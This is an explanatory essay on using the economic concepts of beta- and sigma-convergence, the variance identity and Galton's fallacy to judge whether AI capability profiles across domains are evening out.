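# Sigma-convergence and beta-convergence as tests of whether AI capabilities are evening out

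## What are beta-convergence and sigma-convergence, and how do they carry over to AI?

Growth economists use beta-convergence and sigma-convergence to judge whether poorer economies are catching up with richer ones. Beta-convergence occurs when economies that start lower grow faster, and sigma-convergence occurs when the spread of incomes across economies shrinks. Beta-convergence can occur without sigma-convergence. This distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because when systems score near zero on a new test and pass it a year or two later, observers often infer that AI's abilities are becoming more even. That is a conclusion about sigma-convergence drawn from a low score that rose fast, which is the kind of evidence used for beta-convergence.

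A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use one or more benchmarks to measure a capability domain, a broad kind of task such as mathematics or visual processing. A system's scores across domains at one date form its capability profile. Jaggedness is the unevenness of that profile, usually relative to human performance. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

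Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives a well-known example of uneven AI capabilities. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% right against 90.1% for humans. The survey also contains data that could suggest capabilities are evening out, since some of the largest recent gains came on tasks where AI had been far below human level a few years before. On OSWorld, which tests whether an AI agent can operate a computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

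Researchers also use "jagged" for other kinds of unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concerns performance that can flip with a small change in phrasing or format. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several kinds, including small differences in a model's values that produce large differences in behaviour. Only unevenness between whole domains corresponds to the spread of incomes between economies.

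### Where the economic question came from

The neoclassical growth model, which Robert Solow and others built in the 1950s and 1960s, assumes diminishing returns to capital. The first machines a country installs raise output per worker more than later ones do. An economy with little capital per worker therefore earns a high return on each additional unit, and it should grow faster than richer economies if it resembles them in technology and saving. How much faster depends on how quickly returns fall. Barro and Sala i Martin (1990), in *Economic Growth and Convergence across the United States*, calculated that an economy would close half the gap to its long-run level in 5.5 years if capital's share of income were 0.35. With a share of 0.80, which might apply if capital includes education, it would take about 27 years.

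The data to check such predictions over a century became available only in the 1980s. Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, used Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour of work in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. In 1870 the leader, Australia, produced about eight times as much per hour as last-placed Japan. By 1979 the United States led, and it produced about twice as much per hour as Japan. Baumol regressed each country's growth rate on the logarithm of its 1870 level and found a slope of −0.75 with an R² of 0.88. This slope means that a country that started out twice as productive as another grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly.

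The result did not hold in Baumol's own wider sample of 72 countries with data from 1950, where he found virtually no relation between starting level and growth. Bradford DeLong objected in 1988 that the original 16 countries had all converged by the end of the period, and that the sample left out once-rich countries such as Argentina. He added that errors in the 1870 figures exaggerated the catch-up further. Smith (2024) recounts in *Econometric aspects of convergence* that Baumol largely accepted these criticisms, but that other economists adopted the regression anyway and applied it to different samples.

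Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin then named the two ideas in a 1990 working paper. They observed that earlier writers had used "convergence" to mean both poor economies growing faster and incomes becoming less dispersed, and they labeled the first β and the second σ. In *Convergence across States and Regions* (1991), they used beta-convergence for the question of how fast a particular economy is likely to catch up with the average, and sigma-convergence for the question of how the whole distribution of incomes has behaved.

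### The definitions

Let xᵢ(0) be the level of unit i at the start of a period and xᵢ(T) its level at the end. In economics the level is the logarithm of income per person, because a difference in logarithms corresponds to a proportional gap and a change in the logarithm to a growth rate. The gain is gᵢ = xᵢ(T) − xᵢ(0). The initial-level regression fits a straight line to gains and starting levels:

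gᵢ = a + b·xᵢ(0) + uᵢ

Here a is a constant, b is the slope, and uᵢ is what the line leaves unexplained for unit i. A negative b indicates beta-convergence. The growth model instead uses β, a positive number giving the fraction of a gap that closes per period, so over one period b = −β. (Smith calls the slope itself beta, so convergence there means a negative beta.) Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated β at roughly 2% a year for the American states. At that rate, half of a gap remains after about 35 years.

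Sigma-convergence requires a measure of spread. With n units whose average level at date t is μ(t), the variance is the average squared distance from that mean, and the standard deviation is its square root:

σ(t) = √[ (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ(t) − μ(t))² ]

Sigma-convergence occurs if the standard deviation falls over the period, σ(T) < σ(0), and sigma-divergence occurs if it rises, σ(T) > σ(0). The variance rises and falls with the standard deviation, but only the standard deviation is in the same units as the data. Mendez reports in *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* that the variance of log income across 84 countries rose from 0.924 in 1960 to 1.918 in 2008, then fell to 1.764 by 2019. The standard deviation therefore rose from 0.96 to 1.38, then fell to 1.33. In 2008, a country one standard deviation above the mean log income was about four times as rich as a country at that mean.

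The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Baumol tracked a ratio of this sort across the 16 countries and found that it fell quite steadily, apart from a sharp rise during the Second World War. Dividing by the mean makes sense for incomes in dollars, where proportional gaps matter, but it can mislead for test scores. If three domains score 20, 40 and 60, and each gains 20 points, the standard deviation stays at 16.3 while the coefficient of variation drops from 0.41 to 0.27, even though the gaps between the domains haven't changed.

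Sala-i-Martin remarks in *The Wealth of Regions* that the two kinds of convergence are easy to confuse. Sports rankings show the difference. The ranks in a basketball league run from first to last every season, so their spread never changes and they cannot show sigma-convergence. They can still show beta-convergence, which concerns how quickly a champion falls back to the middle of the table or how long a poor team takes to become a good one. Sala-i-Martin found these questions interesting and, if forced to choose, preferred beta-convergence, because he thought it mattered more how soon poor countries would stop being poor than whether the overall variance was falling.

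Beta-convergence and sigma-convergence often occur together. Across 47 American states and territories, the correlation between income in 1880 and growth over the next 108 years was −0.93, and the standard deviation of log income fell, with interruptions, from 0.54 in 1880 to 0.14 in 1976. But Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992) point out in *Convergence* that a positive β does not ensure a falling variance, because new shocks keep pushing economies apart even as poorer ones catch up.

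Economists also distinguish conditional beta-convergence, in which each economy approaches its own long-run level and these levels may differ. In a sample of 98 countries, Barro and Sala-i-Martin found that poor countries tended to grow faster only after holding constant factors such as school enrolment and government consumption. *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis* (Sala-i-Martin, 1996) reports both conditional beta-convergence and sigma-divergence across 110 countries, so the economies were approaching their own long-run levels while the world distribution spread out.

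### From economies to AI domains

To carry the distinction over to AI, one treats the domains of a capability profile as if they were countries.

| Growth economics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Country or region | Capability domain |
| Logarithm of income per person | Score |
| Growth over a period | Gain in score |
| World distribution of income | Capability profile |

Applied to AI, beta-convergence means that the domains with the lowest scores gain the most points, and sigma-convergence means that the standard deviation of scores across domains falls. Beta-convergence describes what people notice when scores on a hard benchmark rise sharply, but a claim that AI is becoming less jagged requires sigma-convergence. No published study appears to apply the two terms to AI domains by name, and the analogy is imperfect in several ways.

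A capability profile may cover only ten domains, whereas growth economists had data on 48 states or 110 countries. With ten points, a single unusual domain can determine the sign of the slope. Unlike incomes, scores also have a ceiling, usually 100%, so a domain at 95% can gain at most five points.

AI capabilities have no natural common unit either. A dollar buys roughly comparable things in Ohio and Alabama, but ten points on an Olympiad paper and ten points on a clock-reading test don't represent the same amount of capability. Stanford HAI therefore expresses each benchmark score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means five percent better than the baseline. This convention is reasonable, but a different one could give a different spread.

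Researchers decide where one domain ends and another begins, and their choice affects the measured spread. If a system scores 90 in mathematics, 80 in coding and 30 in vision, the standard deviation of its scores is 26.2. If the test designers divide mathematics into four domains, each with a score of 90, the standard deviation falls to 21.9, even though the system has not changed. Economists face a milder version of this problem when they choose between countries and regions, because Ohio exists whether or not anybody measures it, whereas a domain called "visual processing" exists in this form because somebody grouped certain tests together.

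Japan in 1979 was also the same country as Japan in 1870, whereas an AI profile from 2023 and one from 2025 usually belong to different models. A fixed panel, with the same domains and tests at every date, keeps the comparison meaningful, but it tracks a succession of systems rather than one system over time.

It is also unclear whether AI domains have anything like diminishing returns to capital, which would help the weak domains catch up. Developers decide which skills to train, and they may keep investing where they are already strong. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, models training as a limited budget of updates spread over different capabilities, and proves that if the updates stay concentrated, the gains must be unequal by at least a certain amount. Unequal gains alone don't establish whether either kind of convergence is happening,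 because they narrow the gaps between domains if the weak domains gain more and widen them if the strong domains do.

### Convergence between rival models is a separate matter

Much of the recent talk of convergence in AI is about companies. Stanford HAI reports scores from the Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The site converts these votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. The gap between first and fourth was 22 points, down from about 97 a year earlier. Under the standard chess formula, a model with a 97-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 22-point lead wins about 53%. The co-chairs of the Stanford HAI survey call leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another".

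The finding depends on which models one compares. The eight developers in the same chart spanned 168 points, with Meta last at 1,335. The best closed model's lead over the best model with openly downloadable weights widened from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026.

DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* quotes the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky, who found a similar narrowing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best model's premium over the model at the 90th percentile fell from 26% to 6%. The same gap in points becomes a smaller percentage as scores rise, and the percentage also depends on where the index's zero is set. Still, if the gap in points had stayed the same, the 90th-percentile score would have had to more than quadruple to produce the whole fall, so a good part of the narrowing is probably genuine.

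There is a theoretical reason to expect convergence in AI, similar to the one in growth economics. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who raises spending on training about 3.6-fold every year with one who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Because a model's prediction error falls only as a small power of the computation used to train it, each doubling of computation brings less improvement than the last, and the big spender's lead grows, peaks and then shrinks. With the paper's chosen values, the lead peaks a little over three years after the start. The paper's evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range had come very close to the best, but a comparison by model size suggested a constant or growing gap.

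A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proved that the outcome depends on the measure. On any score with an upper bound, the gap between the two developers must vanish in the long run, since both approach the same limit. On a measure without a bound, such as the length of the tasks an AI agent can finish, the gap can persist or grow. It closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is very slow. Convergence on a percentage score may therefore reflect the score's upper limit more than the companies' relative capabilities.

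Convergence between rival models doesn't directly show whether any of them is becoming less jagged. In a grid of scores with one row for each model and one column for each domain, rival models converge when the scores within a column move closer together, while a model's capability profile evens out when the scores within its row do. If two models both score 90 in mathematics and 50 in clock reading, there is no gap between the models, but each has a 40-point gap between domains. Companies that train on similar data with similar methods could well produce models with the same uneven profile. The top models' Arena scores can be close together however uneven each model's capabilities are.

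## How can the lagging domains improve fastest while the spread grows?

Suppose an AI system scores 20 in visual processing and 40 in coding, and its successor a year later scores 70 and 45. The weaker domain gained 50 points and the stronger one gained 5, which is an extreme case of beta-convergence. Yet the gap between them grew from 20 points to 25, and the standard deviation rose from 10 to 12.5, because visual processing now leads coding by more than it used to trail.

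The spread can also grow when no domain overtakes another. In a hypothetical set of four domains, two start at 30 and two at 70. One weak domain rises to 68 and the other stays at 30, while both strong domains reach 85. The weak domains gain 19 points on average and the strong ones 15, and the largest single gain is in a weak domain. The standard deviation still rises from 20 to 22.5, because one weak domain does not improve while the other three domains do.

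### When a negative slope narrows the spread

A domain's final score is its starting score plus its gain. The variance of a sum equals the two separate variances plus twice the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Therefore:

Var(final) = Var(initial) + 2·Cov(initial, gain) + Var(gain)

The covariance is positive if the domains that start high gain more, and negative if the domains that start low gain more. In the two-domain example, the terms add up to 100 − 450 + 506.25 = 156.25, so the final standard deviation is 12.5. The identity holds for any fixed panel, without a theory of growth or any assumption about chance.

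Unequal gains have positive variance, which adds to the spread. The spread falls only if the covariance between starting scores and gains is negative and large enough to outweigh this increase. The slope b of the initial-level regression is that covariance divided by the variance of the starting scores, so the two have the same sign. On a fixed panel, the spread can therefore fall only if b is negative, which means that sigma-convergence requires beta-convergence.

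A negative b is not enough, however, as both examples show. How much more it takes depends on R², the share of the variation in gains that the regression line accounts for. R² equals the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Writing the covariance as b·Var(initial) and the variance of the gains as b²·Var(initial)/R², and then dividing the identity by Var(initial), gives:

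Var(final) / Var(initial) = 1 + 2b + b²/R²

The spread shrinks if this ratio is below 1. For a negative b, that happens only if

|b| < 2R²

The slope is the average number of extra points a domain gains for each point it starts behind. R² measures how closely individual domains follow that pattern. The spread narrows only if R² is high enough, and a steeper slope requires a higher R².

A line through two points fits perfectly, so in the two-domain example R² is 1 and the limit on |b| is 2, which the actual slope of −2.25 exceeded. At a slope of −2, the laggard would have finished as far ahead as it had been behind. In the four-domain example the slope is only −0.1, but R² is about 0.02, so the limit is about 0.04. Starting scores barely predicted which domains improved, since one weak domain gained 38 points and the other gained none.

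R² depends on the slope, so the formula does not imply that gentle catch-up narrows the spread more reliably than steep catch-up. For a given amount of variation in the gains that is unrelated to starting scores, a gentler slope explains less of the total, and R² falls faster than b does. Smith notes that the worse the regression fits, the larger β must be for the variance to fall. (Smith's variance equation omits the square on 1 − β, but the conclusion does not depend on it.) If domains change places while the spread stays exactly the same, the slope is still negative, at −2R². The economist Danny Quah used this case against convergence regressions in 1993.

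By the same algebra, the spread must grow if the standard deviation of the gains is more than twice that of the starting scores, even if the lagging domains gain the most. New AI benchmarks can easily meet this condition. If a system starts with scores between 0 and 10 on every test in a hard new set, the standard deviation of those scores cannot exceed 5. Later gains with a standard deviation above 10 will then widen the spread, whichever tests improve most.

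### Why catch-up can continue without closing the gaps

The identity compares two dates. It leaves open why a distribution might stay wide for decades while its laggards keep catching up. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, explain this with a model in which every unit moves part of the way towards a common level each period and then receives a random shock:

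xᵢ(t) = a + (1 − β)·xᵢ(t−1) + uᵢ(t)

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and the constant a is the same for every unit. The shock uᵢ(t) averages zero, has variance σᵤ², and is independent across units and periods. Since the shocks are unrelated to the previous levels, the covariance between the two is close to zero when there are many units, and the variance follows a simple rule:

σ²(t) = (1 − β)²·σ²(t−1) + σᵤ²

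Catch-up shrinks the variance inherited from the last period, and the new shocks add a fixed amount back. The variance stops changing when the two balance, which happens at

σ²(rest) = σᵤ² / [1 − (1 − β)²]

The square root of this quantity is the resting spread. Larger shocks raise it and faster catch-up lowers it. The spread moves steadily towards this level from any other starting point, and does so faster when β is large because the effects of old shocks fade sooner.

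In this example, β = 0.2 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3, on the same scale as the levels. The resting variance is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, so the resting spread is 0.5. The table shows two groups of units that differ only in their initial spread.

| Period | Spread, narrow start | Spread, wide start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
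| 5 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The slope is −0.2 in every period in both groups, so it can't show on its own whether the spread is growing or shrinking. R² differs between the groups. In the opening period it is about 0.04 for the narrow group, so β, at 0.2, exceeds the limit of 2R² = 0.08 and the spread grows. For the wide group R² is about 0.22, which puts the limit at 0.44, above β, and the spread shrinks. At the resting spread R² is 0.1, so 2R² equals β.

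Within this model, catch-up alone never makes one unit overtake another, since each closes only part of its gap. Reversals come from the shocks. For a national economy, Ahmad and Naz interpret a shock as an unexpected change in production conditions or preferences. For an AI domain, a shock would be anything that moves the score away from what the general catch-up would produce, such as a training method that helps only some domains. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check suits mathematics and coding but does less for open-ended writing. A better image encoder, the part of a model that converts pictures into numbers, helps with vision but does little for algebra. An advance that raises every domain by the same number of points is not a shock, because it changes the term *a* and leaves the spread unchanged.

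Shocks to AI domains are probably not independent. Young and colleagues caution that in real economies the outcome also depends on whether shocks are correlated and whether their variance stays constant. One training method may move several related domains together, and a developer who finds that a method works in mathematics will probably use it there again the following year. If favourable shocks repeatedly affect the same domains, the spread can settle above the level given by the formula. The covariance between shocks and starting levels will be near zero among thousands of counties, but it may be large by chance among ten AI domains. The exact identity is therefore safer than the dynamic model for analysing a single capability profile.

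The model also assumes that all units approach the same long-run level. If their long-run levels differ, catch-up itself can widen the spread.

### American counties, 1970 to 1998

Young and colleagues wrote their paper to explain an actual case, the change in income per person, net of government transfers, across 3,058 US counties between 1970 and 1998. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression line, gave a β of about 2.4% a year, and another method gave 6.6%. Yet the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.2728 to 0.2887 over the same period. The p-value was 0.0017, so a difference this large would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand if the true spread had not changed. That probably overstates the certainty, because the test assumes bell-shaped distributions and the 1998 distribution had a long upper tail.

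Estimated β was 4.6% a year among the counties of California and 5.6% among those of Kansas, yet the standard deviation doubled in California, from 0.165 to 0.333, and fell in Kansas, from 0.228 to 0.180. Of the 50 states, only Kansas and Oklahoma had a statistically significant fall in the standard deviation, while 24 had a significant rise. Sixteen of those 24 also had statistically significant beta-convergence.

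These β estimates come from earlier studies by the same economists, which appear to have held other county characteristics constant. If so, they measure conditional beta-convergence, and the 2R² condition does not apply to them directly because it concerns the simple slope of gains on starting levels. They can still be used to estimate roughly how large the shocks were. If 2.4% a year had been the simple rate of catch-up, about half of each initial gap would have remained after 28 years, and about a quarter of the initial variance. The variance ended 12% higher than it began, so new differences between counties would have had to add about 86% of the 1970 variance.

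Young and colleagues suggest that the counties may have started closer together than their resting spread, as the narrow group in the table does. They also noticed that by 1998 the distribution had developed a sharper peak and a long tail of rich counties, and they suspected that most counties were drawing together while a minority pulled away. The Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality, fell very slightly over the period, so whether the spread grew or shrank depended on the measure.

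A few domains far ahead of the rest could have the same effect on an AI profile, which has so few domains that one would be enough. Smith recommends other measures, such as the interquartile range, when a few units may be driving the variance. The interquartile range is the distance between the top and bottom quarters of a distribution. It ignores how far the extreme units lie from the rest, so it would help show whether a wider spread reflects the whole profile or one exceptional domain. It should supplement the standard deviation, not replace it, because an exceptional domain is part of what people mean by jaggedness.

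### World incomes since 2000

The world distribution of income is a second case, though its spread grew by less. Mendez also ran the initial-level regression decade by decade for 84 countries. Richer countries grew faster in every decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, and poorer ones grew faster from 2000. But the variance of income across the countries kept rising after 2000, from 1.894 to a peak of 1.918 in 2008. Mendez describes this as a lag of about eight years, during which economic crises, swings in commodity prices and conflicts offset the catch-up. The rise was only 1.3%, so it might be more accurate to say that the spread stood still.

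Mendez's figures are new calculations that follow the approach of *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021). With a larger sample of 124 countries, that paper estimated β at 0.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, a pace at which half of a gap would take about 170 years to close. It reports that this catch-up has reduced the variance only since the 2008 financial crisis. Like Young and colleagues' model, it attributes the delay to the spread starting below its resting level.

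Patel and colleagues also estimated β for every combination of starting and ending years. Poorer countries were already growing faster than richer ones in periods that began in the 1990s and ended at the financial crisis, before the variance had begun to fall. Without this result, the apparent lag between catch-up and falling variance might only reflect the use of different periods for the two tests.

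In another study, different periods do account for part of the lag. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) relates each country's income in a given year to its growth over the following ten years. It finds a significant tendency for poorer countries to grow faster from the late 1990s, and a falling standard deviation from the early 2000s. Kremer and colleagues point out that this difference in timing is to be expected, because a slope dated 1999 describes growth up to 2009. Mendez's decade figures are similar. Between 2000 and 2010, the slope was negative and the variance fell from 1.894 to 1.826, although that period includes the increase up to 2008. Comparisons of the two tests on AI scores should use the same start and end dates for both.

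Mendez's results agree with the variance identity over matching dates. Between 2000 and 2019 the slope was −0.0035 a year, which makes b about −0.067 over the 19 years, and R² was 0.069. The limit 2R² is therefore 0.138, well above |b|. The formula gives a final variance of 0.931 times the initial one, which matches the actual fall from 1.894 to 1.764. Starting income explained only 7% of the variation in growth, but that was enough for the spread to shrink because the differences in growth were small compared with the initial income gaps, with a standard deviation only about a quarter as large. AI scores can move much further relative to their initial spread, so a fit this poor would often not be enough.

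Poor countries did not tend to catch up over the full period from 1960 to 2019. Starting income had almost no relation to later growth, with an R² of 0.001, and the variance nearly doubled because countries grew at very different rates. The scores of AI domains will likewise spread out if the domains improve at different rates and the weak ones don't tend to gain more.

*Converging to Converge?*, a comment by Acemoglu and Molina on the work of Kremer and colleagues, disputes what the recent catch-up means, attributing the result to missing controls for each country's unobserved characteristics. Adding these controls turns the regression into a test of conditional beta-convergence. The simple slope and the variance still describe what happened, and the identity connects them.

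When the spread began to shrink also depends on which countries are included. A tutorial that reproduces Kremer and colleagues' results, also called *Converging to Convergence*, finds that the standard deviation peaked at 1.217 in 2000 and fell to 1.173 in 2017. Its sample grows from 109 countries in 1960 to 160 in 1990. *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?* (Johnson and Papageorgiou, 2020) uses the same 110 countries throughout and finds that the standard deviation rose until the mid-1990s, then rose more slowly and began to fall in the mid-to-late 2000s. When new countries join a sample, the spread can change even if no country's income does, and the variance identity no longer holds. Adding a benchmark halfway through a series of AI scores would cause the same problem.

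## What is Galton's fallacy?

Galton's fallacy is to read regression to the mean as evidence that the spread of a population is shrinking. Regression to the mean is the tendency of units that are extreme at one date to be less extreme at another. Because of it, the initial-level regression gives a negative slope even if the spread is the same at both dates, unless every unit keeps exactly its distance from the average. Economists have repeatedly committed Galton's fallacy when studying firms and countries, and it is just as easy to commit when studying AI domains.

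### From family heights to business profits

The English scientist Francis Galton collected the heights of 928 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents for *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, and averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. Children of tall couples were taller than average and children of short couples were shorter, but only by about two-thirds as much as their mid-parents. Galton's book *Natural Inheritance* (1889) put the fraction at one-third for a single parent, so fathers three inches above average had sons about one inch above average.

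Regression did not make heights bunch together over the generations. Galton noticed that each generation had about the same proportion of very tall and very short men as the last, and he explained this by two opposing processes, one "concentrative" and one "dispersive". He measured spread by the distance from the average within which half of a group lies. That distance was 1.7 inches for the population and 1.2 inches for mid-parents, who vary less because averaging two people cancels some of the extremes. Regression by a third meant that the average heights of children from different couples had a spread of only 0.8 inches. But the children of similar couples also differed from one another, with a spread of 1.5 inches. Independent spreads combine through their squares, and 0.8² + 1.5² equals 1.7², so the two processes balanced and the next generation was as varied as the last.

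Galton attributed regression to inheritance from remote ancestors, who are close to average as a group, and compared their influence to water diluting wine. But his table also shows regression from children to parents. The parents of unusually tall children were closer to average than the children were, and mid-parents deviated only one-third as much as their child. A child's height cannot have influenced its parents' heights. *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) plots the data in both directions and concludes that the effect is statistical, not genetic.

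Horace Secrist, an economist at Northwestern University, overlooked that the pattern also runs backward in time. His book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933) drew on ten years of research into department stores and firms in 73 other fields. According to Mind Matters' *Will Mediocrity Triumph?* (2021), Secrist sorted the firms in each industry into four groups by their 1920 results and followed each group's average until 1930. In every case the best groups fell towards the average and the worst rose towards it. Secrist concluded that free competition makes mediocrity the rule, and reviewers in leading economics journals praised the book.

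The statistician Harold Hotelling disagreed in a review later that year. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, quotes his argument that the grouping method produced the convergence. If Secrist had grouped the same firms by their final-year results, the group averages would have moved apart. Hotelling wrote that the real test would be "a consistent diminution of variance" among individual firms rather than group averages. Barro and Sala-i-Martin named this sigma-convergence more than half a century later.

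Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 at both dates, and the scores at the two dates are linearly related with a correlation of 0.6. A unit's expected distance from the average at one date is then 0.6 times its distance at the other, whether we predict the later score from the earlier one or the reverse.

| Units selected | Average position at the start | Average position at the end | Apparent trend |
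|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below average at the start | −10 | −6 | Catching up |
| 10 above average at the start | +10 | +6 | Falling back |
| 10 below average at the end | −6 | −10 | Falling behind |
| 10 above average at the end | +6 | +10 | Pulling ahead |

All four rows describe the same population. Units that start 10 points below the mean end up, on average, 4 points closer to it, so the slope b is −0.4 even though the spread has not changed.

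Hotelling (1934) gave the general rule in a follow-up letter. If the variance stays constant and the correlation between successive values is r, the variance among the averages of finely divided groups shrinks to r² times its original size. Here it falls from 100 to 36. The other 64 is now variance within the groups, because units that started with the same score now differ, with a standard deviation of 8. Secrist followed only the averages, so he missed this variance. Hotelling compared the ten-year study to proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns, then doing the same with other animals.

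The same thing can happen with AI scores. An analyst who picks the domains where models did worst in 2024 will usually find that they have since moved closer to the profile's average. An analyst who picks the domains where models do best today will usually find that they have moved farther from it. This happens even when scores are rising, because the distances are measured from the average at each date.

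The illusion is harder to spot when nobody remeasures the other units. Senn simulates two readings of diastolic blood pressure for 1,000 untreated people, with a correlation of just under 0.8 and almost the same distribution both times. In a typical clinical trial, doctors would recall only the 285 people with high first readings, whose average falls by more than 2 mmHg without any treatment. The doctors would never see the people whose pressure had risen above the threshold in the meantime. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, likewise warn that the effect becomes more noticeable when researchers follow up only people selected by their first measurement. A news story that returns only to the tests AI failed a year earlier has this problem, as does a benchmark whose designers kept only the questions that existing models got wrong.

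### Why an unchanging spread gives a negative slope

Danny Quah brought the argument to research on economic growth. Quah (1990), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, first circulated it as a working paper, and a later version followed in 1993. The core of the proof is short. The gain is the final level minus the initial level, so the slope of the initial-level regression is

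b = [Cov(initial, final) − Var(initial)] / Var(initial)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a limit on the covariance, which cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

Cov(initial, final) ≤ σ(0)·σ(T)

If the spread is the same at both dates, σ(0)·σ(T) equals Var(initial). The covariance therefore cannot exceed Var(initial), so the numerator of b, and hence b itself, is zero or negative. It is zero only if the correlation is exactly 1, which means that no unit has moved relative to the average. In every other case b is negative, so there is beta-convergence even though the spread has not changed.

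In terms of the correlation r, the slope is

b = r·σ(T)/σ(0) − 1

With equal spreads this becomes r − 1, which is −0.4 in the example. A slope of zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for judging whether the spread has changed. At a correlation of 0.6, the slope would still be slightly negative even if the standard deviation rose from 10 to 16.6.

The proof doesn't depend on luck or measurement error. Healy and Goldstein (1978), in *Regression to the mean*, attribute regression to everything that keeps the correlation below 1. Measurement error usually contributes, but so do real short-term fluctuations and lasting differences in growth rates. They show that the correlation falls below 1 even if every unit grows in a straight line, as long as growth rates differ and starting levels don't fully predict the differences. A lagging AI domain may therefore have made real progress because of a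 new training method and still be an instance of regression to the mean. The fallacy is to conclude from this progress that the profile as a whole is evening out.

Healy and Goldstein also point out that the expected amount of regression depends on what one knows about a unit. In their example, a father is 180 cm tall in a population that averages 160 cm. If the correlation is 0.5 and the spread is the same in both generations, his sons should average 170 cm. If he belongs to a social class that averages 166 cm, the expected average for his sons rises to 173 cm. Similarly, if an AI model usually scores low on vision tests, a weak result on one of them is less exceptional than it looks against the whole capability profile, and one should expect less of a rebound.

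### How noisy scores create apparent catch-up

Measurement error can produce a negative slope even if no unit has changed. Suppose an AI system's true ability in each domain stays fixed, and each measured score is that ability plus an independent random error with the same variance at both dates. Suppose also that the test's reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences, is 0.8. Because the errors are unrelated to each other and to true ability, the covariance between the two sets of scores is 0.8 times the variance of either set. The expected slope is therefore 0.8 − 1, or −0.2.

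The lowest scores usually combine real weakness with bad luck. For example, domains that score 10 points below the rest might really be 8 points below on average, with the other 2 points due to error. On a second test they would tend to score 8 points below, which looks like catch-up.

Short tests can easily be this unreliable. If a system answers about half of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 points. If the true levels of the domains have a standard deviation of 10, the true variance is 100 and the error variance is 25, so the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. If the domains' true levels were closer together, the same tests would be less reliable and the spurious slope would be steeper. Reusing the same questions at both dates makes the slope less steep, because some of the luck in the choice of questions carries over. With only ten domains, a single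 estimate could easily be 0.2 above or below the expected slope.

Noise of this kind can hide real divergence. If every true gap between domains widens by 10%, the slope for the true levels is +0.1. With a reliability of 0.8 at the start, the slope for the measured scores is 0.8 × 1.1 − 1 = −0.12, so the weakest domains appear to be catching up when they are falling further behind. The standard deviation of the measured scores correctly shows divergence, rising from 11.2 to 12.1 in the example with 100 questions. Real profiles will seldom consist of fixed abilities plus noise, and Healy and Goldstein consider that case rather rare in practice. But noise adds to whatever regression real changes would produce.

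Taking the starting level from a test before the growth interval only partly avoids the problem. An unlucky score in 2024, for example, would not affect the gain between 2025 and 2026, so the expected slope is zero if the true levels never change and the errors are independent. But Quah (1993) found that regressions of growth on earlier levels can produce a slope of either sign even when the distribution of incomes is not changing.

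If the spread is the same at all three dates, the slope in such a regression is a difference between two correlations:

b = r(2024, 2026) − r(2024, 2025)

Correlations usually weaken as dates get further apart, which makes the slope negative. They can also strengthen if units take turns improving, as these two hypothetical domains do.

| Domain | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 20 | 60 | 60 |
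| Coding | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The gap between the coding and visual processing scores is 20 points in every year, so the standard deviation is always 10. Visual processing starts lower and gains 40 points in the first interval while coding gains none, so regressing that gain on the 2024 scores gives a slope of −2. In the next interval only coding improves, by 40 points, and regressing the later gain on the same 2024 scores gives a slope of +2. The first slope suggests convergence and the second suggests divergence, but the spread doesn't change in either interval.

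### Friedman's reverse regression

Milton Friedman studied under Hotelling soon after the Secrist review, and the problem came up again when he and Simon Kuznets compared the same people's incomes in different years. To avoid the fallacy, he divided income into a permanent component, which persists, and a transitory component, which reflects the circumstances of one year. He later used this division to explain why households with low incomes spend a larger fraction of what they earn. Many of them are having an unusually bad year and spend according to their higher permanent income. He found one survey that grouped households by spending instead, and in it the relationship was reversed. For an AI domain, the permanent component would be the ability that carries over from one model or test to the next, and the transitory component would be everything specific to a single model or test.

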